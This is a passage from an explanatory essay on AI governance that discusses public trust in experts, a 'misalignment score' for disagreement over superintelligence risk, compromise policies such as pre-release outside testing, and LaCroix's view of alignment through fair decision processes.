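Others would leave the decision to experts, and this has some public support. Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026) reports that 54 percent of Americans had at least some trust in independent scientists to make decisions about AI, compared with 47 percent for the general public and 36 percent for Congress. Experts should have more influence over forecasts, although the skeptics and the concerned group in the 2023 forecasting project remained far apart even on those.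 But expertise in machine learning doesn't qualify anyone to decide how much risk other people should accept in exchange for a cure.

Even complete agreement can be a mistake. Suppose everyone in a country would accept up to a 10 percent risk of catastrophe in return for superintelligence, and believes the risk is 1 percent. They all want to build it, so the misalignment score is 0. If the risk is really 20 percent, they have all chosen something they would reject if they knew the risk.

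### Settling on a policy anyway

People who disagree about goals can often agree on what to do. Suppose a third of the public wants a halt, a third wants regulated development and a third wants a race. If all three goals conflict fully, the misalignment score is 0.67. But if 90 percent would accept a law that requires outside testing before a model's release, the score on that law is only 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18.

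Opponents can also trade concessions. If Ruth cares most about testing the largest models and Omar cares most about faster approval for medical AI, a bill that does both may suit both better than no bill, even though each dislikes half of it. A researcher who scored the two questions separately would find conflict on both.

When no compromise or trade is available, people may still agree on how to decide. LaCroix discusses the view that an AI system can count as aligned if its objectives come from a process that stakeholders accept as fair, even if they still disagree about the objectives. LaCroix thinks a fair process can reduce conflict over who has authority but can't solve the whole problem. People with more power, expertise or information will have more influence over any real process, and a system can still fail to pursue objectives that were fairly agreed on.

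Losing a fair vote is also easier to accept when there will be another one. Omar could hope to reverse a halt at a later vote, but Ruth might never get the chance to reverse a race.
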